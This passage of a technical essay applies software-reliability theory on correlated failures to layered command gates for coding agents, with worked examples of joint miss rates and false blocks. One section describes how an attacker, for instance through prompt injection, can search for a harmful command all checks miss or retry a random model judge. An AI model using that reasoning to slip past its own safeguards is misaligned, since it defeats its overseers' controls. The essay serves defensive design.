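The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor substitute for professional engineers. Knight and Leveson had said themselves that the result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that nobody should assume that versions fail independently when calculating reliability, not that N-version programming was useless, and the critics had no data against that claim.

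Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, which makes the question topical again. A developer could have a model write five command checkers overnight. But if the same model writes all five, it may well overlook the same features of the shell each time, so the developer has even less reason than Knight and Leveson's readers had to assume that the checkers fail independently.

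### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why programs written separately don't fail independently. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a task. Each input's difficulty, θ, is the share of those programs that fail on it. For a command gate, the inputs are harmful commands, and θ is the share of possible checks that would miss a given command.

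Pick two checks at random, with no connection between their developers. For one particular command, they fail independently, so the chance that both miss it is θ × θ. To get the joint miss rate over all harmful commands, take the average of θ² across them. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

`P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ`

The squared mean is the result of the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between commands, and it can't be negative. Two checks chosen this way will therefore do worse together, on average, than the product rule implies, unless every command is equally difficult.

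The effect can be large. Here a tenth of harmful commands are hard and the rest are easy:

| Harmful commands | Share | Chance that one check misses | Chance that two checks both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

A single check misses 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, or 5.9%. The product rule would give 0.059², or about 0.35%, for both checks missing. The true joint rate is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0251, or about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. The difference between the two joint rates, 0.0216, is the variance of θ.

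This happens because a command that the first check misses has an 85% chance of being one of the hard ones. The second check therefore has about a 42% chance of missing it, not 5.9%. A third check from the same population would only cut the joint miss rate from 2.5% to about 1.25%, because nearly all the remaining commands are hard and each new check misses half of them.

Text checks have hard inputs of this kind. In dk-runner, the harmful test run has the same command text as an ordinary one, so its difficulty is close to 1 for any check that reads only the text, no matter how many people write such checks or how independently they work.

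Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Under the product rule, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. They chose the distribution of difficulty to illustrate the theory and did not measure it, so the example shows that the product rule can be badly wrong but doesn't establish its typical error.

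Voting can also make matters worse, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. A command gate avoids this problem if every check has a veto, since adding a check can only reduce the number of harmful commands that run. Such a gate resembles the reactor protection system that Littlewood and colleagues use as their main example, in which either of two separate channels can shut down the plant.

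### Measuring the overlap

The formula describes an average over all the checks people might have written. A particular pair may overlap much less or much more, and a developer can't work out θ for a real command without a large collection of separately written checks. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence has to be measured.

A developer can measure whether checks fail on the same commands by running every check on every harmful command in a test set, even after one check refuses it (dk-runner stops at the first refusal), and counting the commands that all the checks allow. CARE's ablations don't provide this count because CARE adds its layers' scores together. Anthropic's study of permission prompts comes closer and suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

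Establishing a low joint rate takes a lot of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must handle about 4,600 representative cases without a failure before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand. The 0.1% joint rate from the product rule would need the same evidence. CARE's main test had only 220 dangerous commands, and few developers will have thousands of realistic ones. Multiplying the rates of separately tested checks can't replace this testing, because it assumes that the checks fail independently.

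### Checks that are weak in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. A wildcard rule and a sandbox clearly do not, because they use different information and fail for different reasons. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs that developers produce by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, so there are two quantities, θA and θB:

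`P(both miss) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB`

The covariance is positive if the commands that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if there is no such tendency, and then the product rule holds. It is negative if one method tends to do well on the commands that are hard for the other, and then the two fail together less often than the product rule predicts. When the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes a variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

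In the earlier example, each check missed 5.9% of harmful commands. The joint rate depends on which commands are hard for each:

| Hard commands for the two checks | Both miss |
|---|---|
| The same tenth | 2.5% |
| Unrelated tenths, which overlap only by chance | 0.35% |
| Two separate tenths, with no overlap | 0.11% |

The individual checks are equally good in all three rows, but the joint rate in the first row is more than twenty times that in the last.

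A mediocre check of a different kind can therefore be a better addition than a good one of the same kind. If the first check is a text check with the figures above, adding a second like it lowers the joint miss rate to 2.5%. Adding a sandbox that misses 20% of harmful commands, independently of the text check, lowers it to about 1.2%. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that two inferior development methods can outperform the two best ones if they differ enough. But a very unreliable second method, even a very different one, may still fail on many of the inputs that are hard for the first.

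Negative covariance is also hard to establish. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found positive covariance in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative covariance in data from an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived, and they see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. It is safer to conclude that different methods should reduce the overlap, other things being equal, by an amount that still has to be measured.

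Unlike the programmers in these studies, developers of command gates often know where a check is weak. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish between keeping development teams apart, making them use different methods, and designing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. The last approach, which they call tailored diversity, suits a command gate well. For example, the best partner for a sandbox is a check for damage inside the project, such as Caper, because another check for writes outside the project would mostly repeat what the sandbox already does.

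### When an attacker chooses the command

Every rate so far is an average over some mix of harmful commands. Using an average is reasonable for a model's mistakes. If the gate misses 0.1% of harmful commands and the model requests ten of them a year by mistake, one should get through about once a century.

An attacker can choose specific commands instead of drawing them from that mix. If a fixed set of checks passes even one harmful command that serves the attacker's purpose, the attacker can look for that command and use it every time. The miss rate for that command is 100%, whether the average miss rate is 2.1% or 0.1%.

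A gate that misses 0.1% of a million possible harmful commands passes a thousand of them. Someone who tried commands from that million at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the thousand within 1,000 attempts. A real attacker would probably do better by studying the checks. If the product is freely available, the attacker can search on a private copy, where the defender sees none of the failed attempts. An attacker who relies on prompt injection also has to get the model to request the command, which narrows the choice of commands, but the 0.1% average still doesn't describe that attacker's chance of getting one through.

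Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. Many users of a coding agent run the same version with similar settings, so a command that works against one of them may work against thousands. Adding an identical copy of a check provides no extra protection, because the copy lets through every command that the original does.

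They still defend the use of probability in security. Even if an attacker knows exactly what to do, the defender doesn't know who will attack, what they have discovered or when they will succeed. Useful quantities include the time until the first successful intrusion and the effort it takes, neither of which is measured by a benchmark's miss rate. Using different kinds of checks can increase both the time and the effort, because the attacker needs a single request that satisfies all of them.

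The difference affects which checks are worth having. Suppose a broad check stops 90% of every kind of harmful command, while a narrow check stops every write outside the project but nothing else. If half of harmful commands involve such writes, the broad check is far better against mistakes, because it misses only 10% of harmful commands and the narrow check misses 50%. But an attacker who wants to change a file in the home folder can search for one of the 10% of such commands that the broad check misses, whereas the narrow check stops them all. Kernel limits and ShellPlan's theorems are attractive mainly because they too cover every command of a certain kind, provided that their assumptions hold.

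An attacker may also get past a check that has some randomness, such as a model judge, by repeating the request. If a judge wrongly approved a particular request 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one approval in twenty attempts. Claude Code's rule of going back to the user after three blocks in a row helps by limiting the number of attempts that a model decides alone.

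### What each extra check costs

Harmless commands also have to pass every check. If four independent checks each block 2% of them, the share that at least one check blocks is

`1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078`

or about 7.8%. In a session of fifty harmless commands, the chance of at least one mistaken block rises from 64% with one check to 98% with four.

Overlap helps when checks wrongly block harmless commands. If all four checks block the same harmless commands, the total share blocked stays at 2%, but if they never block the same one, it reaches 8%. Ideally, the checks would make different mistakes about harmful commands and the same mistakes about harmless ones. Developers can't easily arrange this, because checks that look at different evidence tend to make different mistakes about both.

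The gate with the shared parser shows when another check isn't worth adding. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful, and each check independently blocks 2% of the harmless ones. A fourth check would block about 186 more harmless commands. If it used the same parser, it would stop only one more harmful command in about every 110,000 commands, with roughly 2,100 mistaken blocks for each harmful command stopped. If it did not use the parser and stopped 90% of the harmful commands the other checks missed, there would be about 100 mistaken blocks for each one stopped. That is still a lot, but it could be worthwhile if the harm were serious enough.

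A gate could block fewer harmless commands by refusing a command only when at least two of the four checks flag it. If the checks are independent, this would cut the share of harmless commands blocked from 7.8% to 0.23%. But if each check misses 10% of harmful commands, the share of harmful commands that get through would rise from 0.01% to 0.37%. An attacker would also have an easier task, because a harmful command could run even if one check flagged it.

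A check can refer doubtful commands to a person instead of refusing them, but approval fatigue then makes the checks dependent in another way. A new check that produces many unnecessary prompts can make the person who answers them less reliable, even if the check's decisions are unrelated to theirs. Adding the check could then raise the joint miss rate.
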